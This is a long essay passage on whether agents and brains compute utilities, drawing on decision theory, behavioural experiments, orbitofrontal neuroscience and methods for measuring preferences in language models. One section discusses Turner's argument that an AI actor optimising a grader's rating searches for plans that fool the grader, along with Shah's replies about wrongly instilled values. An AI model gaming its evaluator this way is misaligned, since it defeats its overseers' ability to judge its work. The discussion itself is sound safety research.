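With the original unit, she would even turn down guaranteed success for a gamble with equal chances of success and her old job, if the result would reveal whether the product works. Guaranteed success has a free energy of 0.71, and the gamble has (0.71 + 1.11) / 2 − 0.69 = 0.22. Preferring a gamble to its own best result violates independence, so no utility function on these observations fits her choices. A theorist could add "she learned something" to the outcome, but how much she learns depends on what she believed beforehand, so the outcomes would have to include her earlier beliefs.

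The information term has a practical justification. An agent that plans perfectly values information only because it leads to better choices later. To work out how much better, the agent has to consider what it would do after every possible observation. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. It sometimes leads to a bad choice, such as the engineer's gamble when she has no later decision to make.

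Critics of active inference object that an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise would shut itself in a dark, quiet room, where it could predict everything. Defenders usually answer that the room offers little information and that a goal distribution can make darkness surprising. This is a good answer, but its second point works only because the goal distribution encodes a preference for something besides predictability.

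### Seeking a high score from an evaluator

An agent that cares only about its observations might settle for convincing signs of success. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry in 2022 about systems in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many each plan would produce. If the actor cares only about the rating, it has a reason to make diamonds when that is the best way to get a high rating, but just as much reason to look for a plan that makes the grader overestimate.

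Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about following plans that she would rate as working hard. In the second case, he would have a motive to search for plans that fool his model of her, which he could do without tampering with anything. In another of Turner's examples, plans are rated as Albert Einstein would rate them after thinking for a while, and a plan that would have fooled Einstein can exist even though he is dead.

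The risk grows as the actor searches more plans. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the grader into giving its highest rating. An actor that samples three plans at random has about a 3 in a million chance of finding such a plan, while one that samples ten million is almost certain to find one. An actor that studies the grader's weaknesses could find one much faster. Errors of this kind also affect an actor that isn't trying to fool the grader, because the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that designers won't manage to train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

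Turner criticises agents that seek a high rating, but he accepts other uses of evaluation. A person can think of a few plans and pick the one that feels best without caring about the feeling itself. Designers may also give ratings during training, because the trained system need not seek them. In a discussion of his earlier essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a commenter said that designers would still need some way to capture the benefits of planning. Turner replied that planning itself was not the problem. He thinks designers create a needlessly hard problem when they make an agent optimise a grader's output instead of giving it the intended value directly.

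Turner imagines how the first child might think. On his way into school, the child's friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will still be thinking about the game in maths class and will learn less as a result. This prediction conflicts with his concern for working hard, so he looks for the cause and identifies the conversation. He asks another boy about a maths problem and walks away. He never looks for the plan that would get the highest rating for hard work.

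On Turner's account, a value is a collection of influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might reach for it when she sees it, and plan to get some when she is hungry and knows where to find it. She would still value candy if we removed or weakened one of these influences. There may be no single quantity in her head that we could call "the candy value" and maximise.

Turner's sketch of a program for a diamond-seeking agent does contain an evaluator. The program starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes. It predicts the consequences of each change in turn, rates them for diamonds, and accepts a change that improves the rating. When it finds no more improvements, it carries out the plan. This agent searches far fewer plans than the expected utility planner, and its rating concerns diamonds rather than anyone's opinion about diamonds, but it still scores predicted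 outcomes. His argument is therefore about what an agent seeks and how widely it searches, and doesn't imply that a good agent would have no evaluator.

### Whether instilling values directly avoids the problem

Rohin Shah replied that Turner had compared a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values. A mother who tries to make her son value hard work might instead produce a child who values difficult tasks, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Someone training a diamond-making system might mistakenly reward it for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and so produce one that makes pictures. Or the training might instil a liking for pretty, transparent rocks, and the system might later fill the universe with quartz.

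These systems would not be trying to fool anyone, but they would pursue the wrong thing as competently as the second child pursues ratings. Shah adds that considering only two or three plans does not by itself make an agent safe, because its safety then depends on how it came up with those plans.

One of Turner's defenders answered that Shah had conflated how the agent should think with how designers can get it to think that way. Training can go wrong in either design, since the designers might also end up with the wrong grader. A system that seeks high ratings has the further problem that one part of it is looking for mistakes in another.

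Shah doubted that this made much difference. Designers need much the same tools to notice that they are instilling the wrong value as to stop an actor from fooling a grader. A grader could also be much better than the one in Turner's example. It might examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and prevent the actor from becoming more capable unless the grader improved too. A grader also lets designers postpone a decision they are unsure about. If they don't know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, it can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them find out, whereas designers who instil a value directly have to decide what to reward.

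Turner's strongest point is that one design needs less accuracy than the other. Two people can value learning and good grades in slightly different proportions and both do well at school, whereas a grader has to be right about every plan that an actor searching for its errors might find. But only small differences in values are tolerable, such as a child caring a little more about grades than his mother hoped. A system that prefers quartz is too far off, and nobody in the exchange could say how close to the intended value training is likely to come.

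Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might behave, thought the argument mixed up two descriptions of an agent. In the first, the agent does whatever it rates highly, which is true of nearly anyone who acts on a plan because it seems good. In the second, the agent wants to have high ratings, like a hedonist who looks for ways to make his own thoughts feel good. Turner accepted the distinction and said he objected only to the second.

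### Thoughts that carry their own valence

Byrnes's theory of the brain is an example of the first description. He proposes that every thought has a *valence*, a signal that tells the brain whether to keep the thought or drop it. A thought in this sense can be a plan, a memory or an idea about what to do next. He presents the theory as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. It works roughly as follows:

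1. One system, mainly the cortex, produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym".
2. A large set of learned predictors estimates what the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or a need for more energy. One of them guesses the valence.
3. Older and mostly innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with information about hunger, pain and so on. They accept the guessed valence or replace it with another.
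4. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and can lead to action. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces another.

People can therefore compare options one after another, without having them all in mind at once. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming home through a kelp forest. At a fork, it thinks of turning right towards a reef where it often feeds. If this thought has a lower valence than the thought of going home, the thought disappears and the fish swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. If the valence is higher, the fish turns. Byrnes suspects that the mechanism descends from something like the way bacteria swim, where they keep going while conditions improve and change direction more often when conditions get worse.

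Valence differs from pleasure. Someone who is cold may not enjoy climbing the stairs, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" can still have positive valence because it includes being warm afterwards. Byrnes adds that people do something only when the thought of doing it has positive valence. He regards this as almost true by definition, so evidence for the theory would instead have to show that the brain contains a signal with these effects.

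Byrnes's model of the brain has an evaluator, in the sense of a distinct part that scores candidates, because predictors and innate circuits score thoughts that another system produces. But these scores, called valence, don't supply a utility function on outcomes, because they belong to thoughts and the same action can figure in several thoughts. For one person, "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence and "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" negative valence, although both describe the same trip. Jeffrey's theory also assigns values to propositions, but it requires these two to have the same desirability if she is certain that both descriptions are true of any trip she makes. Valence needn't meet this condition, so what she does may depend on which thought comes to her first.

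Byrnes's theory also explains how someone could become a hedonist in his sense. The valence signal helps control which thoughts survive, and a copy of it goes to the system that models the world. People can therefore predict how a thought will feel, just as they can predict what a room will look like. Someone could then make a plan in order to have thoughts that feel good. Most plans have other purposes, such as getting a sweater, even though the brain uses valence to choose them.

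### When the choices are the same

Suppose the policy learner has practised until it takes the lift whenever the lift works and the ramp whenever it doesn't. A planner that scores deliveries makes the same choices. On the "as if" view of utility, the same function describes both robots' choices, and it doesn't matter that only the planner evaluates outcomes.

The difference may appear when the situation changes. If the robots move to a building that has only stairs and a goods hoist, the planner can compute which leads upstairs if its model covers both. The policy learner has no weights for either and has to learn from scratch, unless it has learned something general about ways of going up. An evaluator can also fail in new situations. If the planner learned to score deliveries from examples in which someone was always there to receive the letters, it may give an equally high score to leaving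 them outside an office that closed a year ago.

A policy that coped with every change would have to contain much of what a planner knows. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that choose nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to their environment. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change is in force and that its decisions don't alter the relevant parts of the environment. An observer who knows the agent's utility function can then work out an approximate model of cause and effect from the agent's choices alone.

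For example, suppose a hidden condition decides which of two treatments works better. The first cures 80 per cent of patients who have the condition and 20 per cent of those who don't, and the second cures the same share of both groups. The observer varies how common the condition is and sees the agent switch to the first treatment when more than 25 per cent of patients have it. At 25 per cent, the first treatment cures 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35 per cent of patients, so the agent's choices imply that the second also cures 35 per cent.

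The theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents this model internally, and it can't show that the agent has an evaluator, because it takes the utility function as given. But it limits how different the two robots can be. The wider the range of changes under which a policy keeps choosing well, the more its choices must reflect how the world works, whether or not it has a separate part for predicting outcomes.

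The robots also differ in how they use extra time to think. Given a thousand times longer, the planner can consider more routes and may find a better one, or one that its evaluator overrates. The policy learner chooses as before, because it has no search to extend. Designers can have it use the extra time to generate many plans, but then it needs a way to choose among them. A knockout tournament between plans would avoid numerical scores, but its comparisons could misjudge unusual plans, as scores can.

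Turner and his critics disagree about what happens when a person considers many plans. One commenter observed that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also one that fools him. He asked whether someone who searches widely enough ends up, in effect, optimising his own ratings. Turner said no, because such a person still cares about the results and will avoid plans he expects to mislead him.

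That answer is convincing for errors the person can foresee, since a child who values hard work won't try to imagine arguments that might talk him out of it. It is less convincing for errors he can't foresee. Another reader imagined the same child learning from a popular book that brain surgery can cure various conditions, then asking a friend to operate on him to make him less distracted. Turner agreed that the child could make a mistake like this. The more plans the child considers, the more likely he is to come across one that wrongly seems good to him, even though he isn't looking for one.

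## Whether people and animals choose by computing value

Programmers can read a robot's code to find out whether it scores outcomes, but researchers who study people and animals have to use less direct methods. They look for choices that a scoring procedure would not produce, change what an outcome is worth to see whether behaviour changes too, and record the activity of brain cells while animals choose.

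Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, sort theories of choice into three groups by whether and how the brain computes values. In *value-first* theories, the brain gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options, and the person chooses the option with the highest value. Prospect theory is one of these, and so is expected utility theory if we read it as a description of the brain. In a middle group of theories, the brain still values options or their features, but those values depend partly on the other options available. In regret theory, for example, a prize is worth less if another gamble might have paid more. In *comparison-only* theories, the brain compares options without computing their values, much as a pan balance tips towards the heavier of two objects without measuring the weight of either.

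These theories make different predictions when the menu changes. On a value-first theory, someone who prefers a banana to a sandwich will still prefer it when we add an apple. But consistent choices don't prove that someone has stable values. As Vlaev and colleagues point out, a person without them will also choose consistently if she always compares options with the same familiar things.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

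In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment with pairs of bets, of which this is a typical example:

- **Safe bet:** a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the safe bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion explained this reversal. In 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money and tighter controls, and the reversal persisted.

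Suppose someone finds a long-shot bet as good as $6 and a safe bet as good as $4, but prefers the safe bet to the long shot. No utility function fits all three attitudes. She would pay $6 for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $4, losing $2.

Her choices alone may still be consistent. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most reversals happen because people overprice the long shot, probably because a question about dollars draws attention to the $16. A utility function might therefore summarise someone's choices but not the prices she sets. Lichtenstein and Slovic went further, concluding that people construct a preference when asked for one, rather than looking up a value they already have.

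The list of possible answers also affects how people value a gamble. Vlaev and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged what a 50 per cent chance of £200 was worth. The most popular answer was £60 when the options were £40, £50, £60 and £70, and £100 when they were £90, £100, £110 and £120. Participants may have taken the list as a hint about what was reasonable. If so, they could still have had a value in mind, but it was vague enough for a hint to raise it by two thirds.

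How much people will pay to avoid pain also depends on context. In another experiment, participants received one electric shock and then said how much they would pay to avoid fifteen more. They offered more when the shock was worse than other recent ones, and their offers depended heavily on the cash they had been given for that trial.

### Cycles and changes of mind

Overpricing can't explain cycles in plain choices, which Tversky claimed to have found in 1969. He used five gambles that differed in small steps:

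| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chance of winning each gamble as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. He expected people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C and so on. But he expected them to choose E over A, because the difference in probability between those two was easy to see. He picked eight people who had tended to choose this way in a preliminary session and offered them each pair 20 times. Several of them usually chose in a cycle.

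The word "usually" leaves room for another explanation, because nobody made the same choice every time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that people may have transitive preferences that change from moment to moment. Suppose someone spends a third of her time with each of these rankings of three gambles:

- X over Y over Z
- Y over Z over X
- Z over X over Y

She then chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle although she never has a cyclic preference, much like the majority votes of the company board whose members each vote consistently.

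Data could rule out this explanation, because any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so the three frequencies can't add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If she made each choice 90 per cent of the time, the frequencies would add up to 2.7, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his co-authors applied tests of this sort to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with changing transitive preferences.

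Their result removes much of the evidence against transitivity, but it doesn't show that each person has a single utility function. If a person's ranking of the options changes between trials, each ranking needs its own function, and even an observer who knows all of these functions can predict only how often she will choose a given option.

### How robust the Allais pattern is

Random variation also complicates the best-known evidence against independence. People who show the Allais pattern take a sure million over a gamble that will very probably pay at least as much, but choose the gamble with the larger prize when both options will probably pay nothing. In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko surveyed 81 experiments from 29 studies. They found that the pattern is common when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one,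 and when people see each lottery as a simple list of probabilities. It tends to reverse with some combinations of probabilities.

Allais's second example was the common ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of $4,000. If we divide both chances by four, many prefer a 0.2 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both expected utilities by four.

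But suppose someone maximises expected utility with random errors, and makes more errors when two options are close. If $4,000 has a utility of 1 and $3,000 a utility of 0.85, the safer option is better by 0.05 in the first choice and by only 0.0125 in the second. If she takes the safer option 80 per cent of the time in the first choice, she would take it about 58 per cent of the time in the second. She would then switch from safe to risky about 33 per cent of the time and from risky to safe about 12 per cent. The common pattern would be nearly three times as frequent as its opposite, even though her underlying preferences satisfy independence.

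In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tested this explanation on 900 people. They asked participants what amounts would make the options equally good, because errors in these valuations should not favour one direction. The valuations showed no systematic common ratio preference, although the same people's choices could still show the effect. This supports expected utility as a summary of what people prefer on average, but makes it less accurate about any single choice.

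### Whether people want to obey the axioms

If someone breaks an axiom and is still happy with her choice after thinking it over, calling it a mistake needs further argument. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky had people make the choices in Allais's problem, then gave them written arguments for and against the independence axiom. Most of those who had broken the axiom stood by their choices.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in 2022. They asked participants which of several general rules, including independence and transitivity, they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries. Whenever a choice broke a rule they had accepted, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict and let them change the choice or the rule. Many changed the choice and kept the rule. Few participants wanted to follow the contrary rules that the experiment also offered, so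 they were not simply agreeing to every rule they read.

Slovic and Tversky's participants saw the axiom presented as one side of an argument about a choice they had already made. Nielsen and Rehbeck's had endorsed it before choosing, so they may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Neither experiment can establish what rationality requires. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's counts against the idea that everyone who shows the Allais pattern has a settled attitude to risk, like the agent in Buchak's theory, since many who showed it regarded it as a mistake.

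### Ranking against remembered examples

None of these experiments reveals the procedure that produced the choices. *Decision by sampling*, a comparison-only theory that Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown published in 2006, describes one procedure in detail:

1. Pick a feature of one option, such as the size of the prize.
2. Compare it with one other example of that feature, either from the other option or from memory.
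3. If the comparison is favourable, add one to that option's counter.
4. Repeat until one counter reaches a threshold, and choose that option.

The comparisons record only which amount is larger. Even so, the procedure can produce choices that look like diminishing marginal utility. Suppose someone remembers the amounts £2, £3, £5, £8, £12, £20, £35, £70, £150 and £400. A prize of £10 is larger than four of these, £50 is larger than seven, and £90 and £130 are each larger than eight. The first extra £40 moves the prize up three places in the ranking, the next £40 moves it up one, and the last £40 doesn't move it, because people come across many small sums and few large ones. Vlaev and colleagues note that the theory explains several other standard patterns in the same way, including the tendency to overestimate small probabilities.

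The theory implies that we could change someone's apparent utility function by changing the amounts she has seen recently. Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris tested this in 2015. They gave each group gambles with a different distribution of prizes, and the utility functions they fitted to the groups' choices differed in shape, as predicted.

In 2019, a larger team that included Stewart and some sceptical economists reported finding the same effect again, but they also found it in experiments where decision by sampling predicted none. The effect disappeared when they compared choices directly, without fitting a utility function. Their simulations suggested that fitting a slightly wrong model to different sets of gambles could create the effect. The theory may still be right about memory, but its most striking evidence no longer supports it.

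This account is also more compatible with utility than it first appears. The share of remembered amounts that a prize beats is a number between 0 and 1. As long as a person's memories stay the same, an observer could use that number to help predict her choices. The utility function would then summarise her choices, but she would not compute it.

### The priority heuristic

Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a simpler comparison-only procedure in 2006. Their *priority heuristic* for gambles with no losses goes through up to three questions and stops at the first that gives an answer:

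1. Do the smallest possible gains differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain? If so, choose the gamble with the better minimum.
2. If not, do the chances of those smallest gains differ by at least 10 percentage points? If so, choose the gamble with the smaller chance of its minimum.
3. If not, choose the gamble with the larger maximum gain.

In Allais's lotteries, the smallest gain is $1 million in lottery 1 and nothing in lottery 2. The $1 million difference is more than a tenth of the top prize of $5 million, so the heuristic picks lottery 1 at the first question.

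Lotteries 3 and 4 can both pay nothing, so the first question doesn't separate them. The second doesn't either, because their chances of paying nothing, 89 and 90 per cent, are too close. Lottery 4 is chosen on the third question because its prize is larger. The heuristic therefore produces the Allais pattern without weighting any outcome by its probability.

Brandstätter and his colleagues reported that the heuristic predicted majority choices better than cumulative prospect theory across four sets of published problems. But it makes absurd predictions for some other choices. Someone using it would take $11 for certain over a 0.99 chance of $100, because the minimum gains differ by more than $10. Its inventors restrict it to difficult choices between gambles of similar average value, but people would then need some way to recognise such choices before using it.

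Michael Birnbaum tested the family of procedures the heuristic belongs to by varying one feature at a time. He found that people trade features off. A difference too small to decide a choice by itself can change the choice when combined with another difference. The order in which people read about the options is also relevant, since someone who values each option separately should finish reading about one before turning to the next. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, cite laboratory studies in which people preferred to go through the options one feature at a time. But when Eric Johnson and colleagues recorded which numbers people uncovered on a screen in 2008, people often moved between a prize and its own probability, as they would if they were combining the two.

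### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Most of these tests used a few dozen gambles, which theorists had often chosen to support or undermine a particular theory. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published the choices that more than 14,000 people made within about 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict how often people would choose each gamble, and limited each network to the form of a particular theory. One network could learn any utility function but had to weight utilities by the stated probabilities, as expected utility theory does. Another could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory. A third could give each gamble any value but had to assess each gamble separately. A fourth received both gambles together and did not have to assess them separately.

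The network modelled on prospect theory predicted people's choices better than the one modelled on expected utility theory. The network that received both gambles together predicted them better than any network that had to value each gamble separately. Assigning each gamble a fixed value therefore can't fully capture how people choose, whatever form those values take.

The comparison-only theories did not predict choices best either. The team's best interpretable model contains two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities, and it mixes them differently depending on the pair of gambles. This puts it in Vlaev and colleagues' middle group. The data are choice frequencies across many people, though, so some of the mixture may come from differences between people. A model that predicts choices well also need not describe how anyone makes them, as Friedman and Savage argued with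 their example of the billiard player.

### Working for food that has lost its appeal

Experimenters can learn more about the procedure by changing an outcome's value after an animal has learned how to get it. In the outcome-devaluation test, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection that causes nausea. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn to press less by getting food it no longer wants.

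Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, explains that the result shows whether a rat is pressing the lever towards a goal or out of habit. A *goal-directed* rat uses the knowledge that the lever produces this food and that the food is now worth having, so it presses less as soon as it no longer wants the food. A rat with a *habit* has only a link between the lever and pressing, which earlier rewards strengthened, so it keeps working for food it doesn't want.

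Rats both plan and act on stored learning. In 1982 Christopher Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets had made them ill, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. The moderately trained rats behaved like the planner that learns the lift is broken and takes the ramp without a failed trip. The overtrained rats behaved like the policy learner or the value learner. The test can't distinguish between those two, because a stored value for pressing would be as out of date as a stored tendency to press.

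This is some of the clearest evidence that animals predict outcomes and evaluate them when they choose. It does not show that they have a full utility function, because a rat that could only tell wanted food from unwanted food would behave the same way.

The test also raises the question of why food loses value after a meal. Juechems and Summerfield propose in *Where does value come from?* that animals track their distance from several desired states, or *setpoints*, and that a reward is whatever reduces this distance. Suppose a monkey is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food, so its distance from the setpoint is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water would reduce this by 0.76 and one unit of food by 0.53, so it drinks. After three units of water, another would reduce the distance by only 0.16 and a unit of food would reduce it by 0.93, so it eats. They suggest that people have similar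 setpoints for money, health and moral worth. On this theory, the value of water depends on the animal's state, but the animal still scores outcomes, and the negative of the distance serves as a utility function on its internal states.

### The search for habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in 2009 that overtraining affects people too. Participants who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those who had practised for one day did not.

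Others have struggled to repeat this result. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining people. Four laboratories then ran a joint study, with the analysis planned in advance, and reported in 2022 that longer training had no overall effect. They also found signs that it produced habits in less anxious participants, but they had not set out to test this.

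People may form habits that they can easily override. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had participants practise pressing a particular key for each symbol, and then changed some of the pairs. Participants pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but those who had practised for several days often pressed the old ones when forced to respond within a fraction of a second. So the failures show that people who have time to think are hard to catch working for something they don't want, but not that people evaluate outcomes before everything they do.

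### Values in the orbitofrontal cortex

If animals evaluate outcomes, some of their neurons should encode those evaluations. Much of the search for these neurons has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

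The monkey's choices show how much it values each juice. If it chooses one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B when offered both, then one drop of A is worth three of B to that monkey. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the offers, others in proportion to the value of the chosen offer, and a third group according to which juice the monkey chose. Their firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so the signals did not represent a planned movement. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about this region, neurons there also respond less to an odour that signals a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This is what we would expect if the neurons signal the juice's current value.

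In a follow-up experiment, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad varied the other juice on offer (*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, 2007). Most neurons responded to a given offer the same way whatever the alternative was. That matters for transitivity, because if the signal for each juice stays the same whatever it is compared with, comparing the signals can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

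These signals represent the value of juice in experiments where the monkey always receives the juice it chooses. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether a monkey's brain puts different goods on one scale, but not about whether it weights utilities by probabilities.

### Why a value signal may be something else

Hayden and Niv accept that many neurons fire more for better options, but doubt that these neurons represent value, meaning a number on a single scale that the brain uses to compare goods of any kind. They allow that the brain can compute such numbers, but deny that it usually does.

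Anything that influences choice will be correlated with value, because experimenters infer value from choices. A better juice attracts more attention, prompts faster movements and surprises the animal more when it fails to arrive. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most show no relation to it. When an experiment uses only three or four juices, some neurons that merely identify each juice would, by chance, fire most for the best and least for the worst.

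Their other main objection is that the signals often depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a food when the other food on offer was better and strongly to the same food when the other was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that a signal like this already contains the result of a comparison, so it can't be an input to that comparison. They regard such dependence as the more common finding. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which presents a recent model of the region, instead treats Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's opposite result as established.

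Adaptation could reconcile some of these findings. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, and it may adjust those rates to the range of values on offer in a session. Its response to a juice would then stay the same when the alternative changed from trial to trial, but would change if the options were better throughout the session.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Researchers would show a monkey a new combination of two pictures, each of which signals 0.1 ml of juice, and compare how its neurons respond with how they respond to a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. Neurons should respond alike to both displays if they represent value, but not if they identify pictures. The test doesn't assume that 0.2 ml is worth twice as much as 0.1 ml, because both displays signal the same total amount. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run it.

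### Changing choices with electric current

Experimenters can alter the neurons' activity to test whether it affects choices or is only correlated with them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes two such experiments, in which monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other and then chose between them.

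In the earlier study, a current of 50 microamperes, and more weakly one of 25, shifted the monkeys' choices in a direction that depended on the range of amounts on offer, as expected if the neurons adapt to that range. Suppose that in one session juice A varies between 0 and 2 units of value and juice B between 0 and 10, and the neurons for each juice use their whole range of firing rates. If the current raises both firing rates by a tenth of that range, it adds 0.2 units to A and 1 unit to B, and the monkey should choose B more often. Attention or general excitement would not obviously produce that pattern. The shift disappeared at 100 microamperes or more, and at 125 the monkeys' choices became more erratic when the current was on during the second offer.

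The 2022 experiment used much weaker currents, from 5 to 15 microamperes. The monkey's choices became more erratic in the 42 sessions when the current was on during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, but not in the 49 sessions when it was on during the first offer. The current did not substantially change how much of one juice the monkey would give up for the other in either case, and it did not slow the monkey down or lead it to abandon more trials. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region helps compare values as well as represent them.

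The range effect is the better evidence for values because it fits a specific prediction about what the neurons represent. The weaker currents show that the region takes part in the comparison, but disrupting a comparison of features would also make choices erratic.

Experiments in rodents have given conflicting results on whether animals need the orbitofrontal cortex for such choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off its inner part in rats and found no change in how they chose between goods. The inactivation did work, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task. Switching off the outer part in an earlier study had not changed such choices either. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that inactivating a neighbouring part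 made choices between juices erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and an area connected to it.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*. They think that the region represents how a task works, which helps an animal predict outcomes, and that animals can do without it when they have experienced the values directly. Rats that have made the same choice hundreds of times may have other ways to make it.

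More recent recordings support the middle group of theories. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) gave monkeys options with several features, showed each feature as a separate picture and tracked where the monkeys looked. The recorded neurons represented the value of the feature the monkey was looking at, regardless of the option's other features. If monkeys usually choose this way, their brains compute values for parts of an option and may never add them up.

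### Learning a preference without learning a value

Hayden and Niv suggest that people and animals often learn a policy directly when they seem to be computing values, as the robot did when it learned to take the lift. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor that learns from a critic may end up giving them weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets 3 drops, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

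Some researchers cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn which options to take or avoid without learning how much each is worth. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. The first sometimes won money and never lost any, while the second sometimes lost money and never won any, yet participants tended to choose the second. People who had learned how much each option was worth would not choose this way, but people who had learned only which option in each pair to take and which to avoid would. However, a person who stored values relative to the average of each pair would make the same mistake, so the experiment is evidence against values on one common scale, not against values of every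 kind.

Defenders of a common scale have replied to both the neural and the behavioural evidence. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, attributes inconsistent choices to the energy that neurons need to represent values precisely. A brain that represents values roughly uses less energy, so it may be better off overall even if it sometimes chooses the worse option. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, separates a currency that the brain uses while choosing from one that it uses while learning. The actor with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 compares no values when it acts, but its critic had to put every reward on one scale during training. If the actions had led to juice, food and rest instead of different amounts of juice, that scale would have had to cover all three.

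## Whether trained AI systems have stable utilities

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are in some ways easier to study than monkeys. A researcher can give a model thousands of choices in an afternoon, start from the same state each time, and read every number inside the network. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, without writing in a utility function. A trained model need not seek the reward it was trained on, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it has a utility function.

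### From forced choices to numbers

In the usual method, a researcher describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, and asks the model which it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer. The model's answers are partly random, so the researcher repeats each question, swapping the order of the outcomes half the time.

The next step is to fit a *random-utility model*, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average. In the version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

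P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z.

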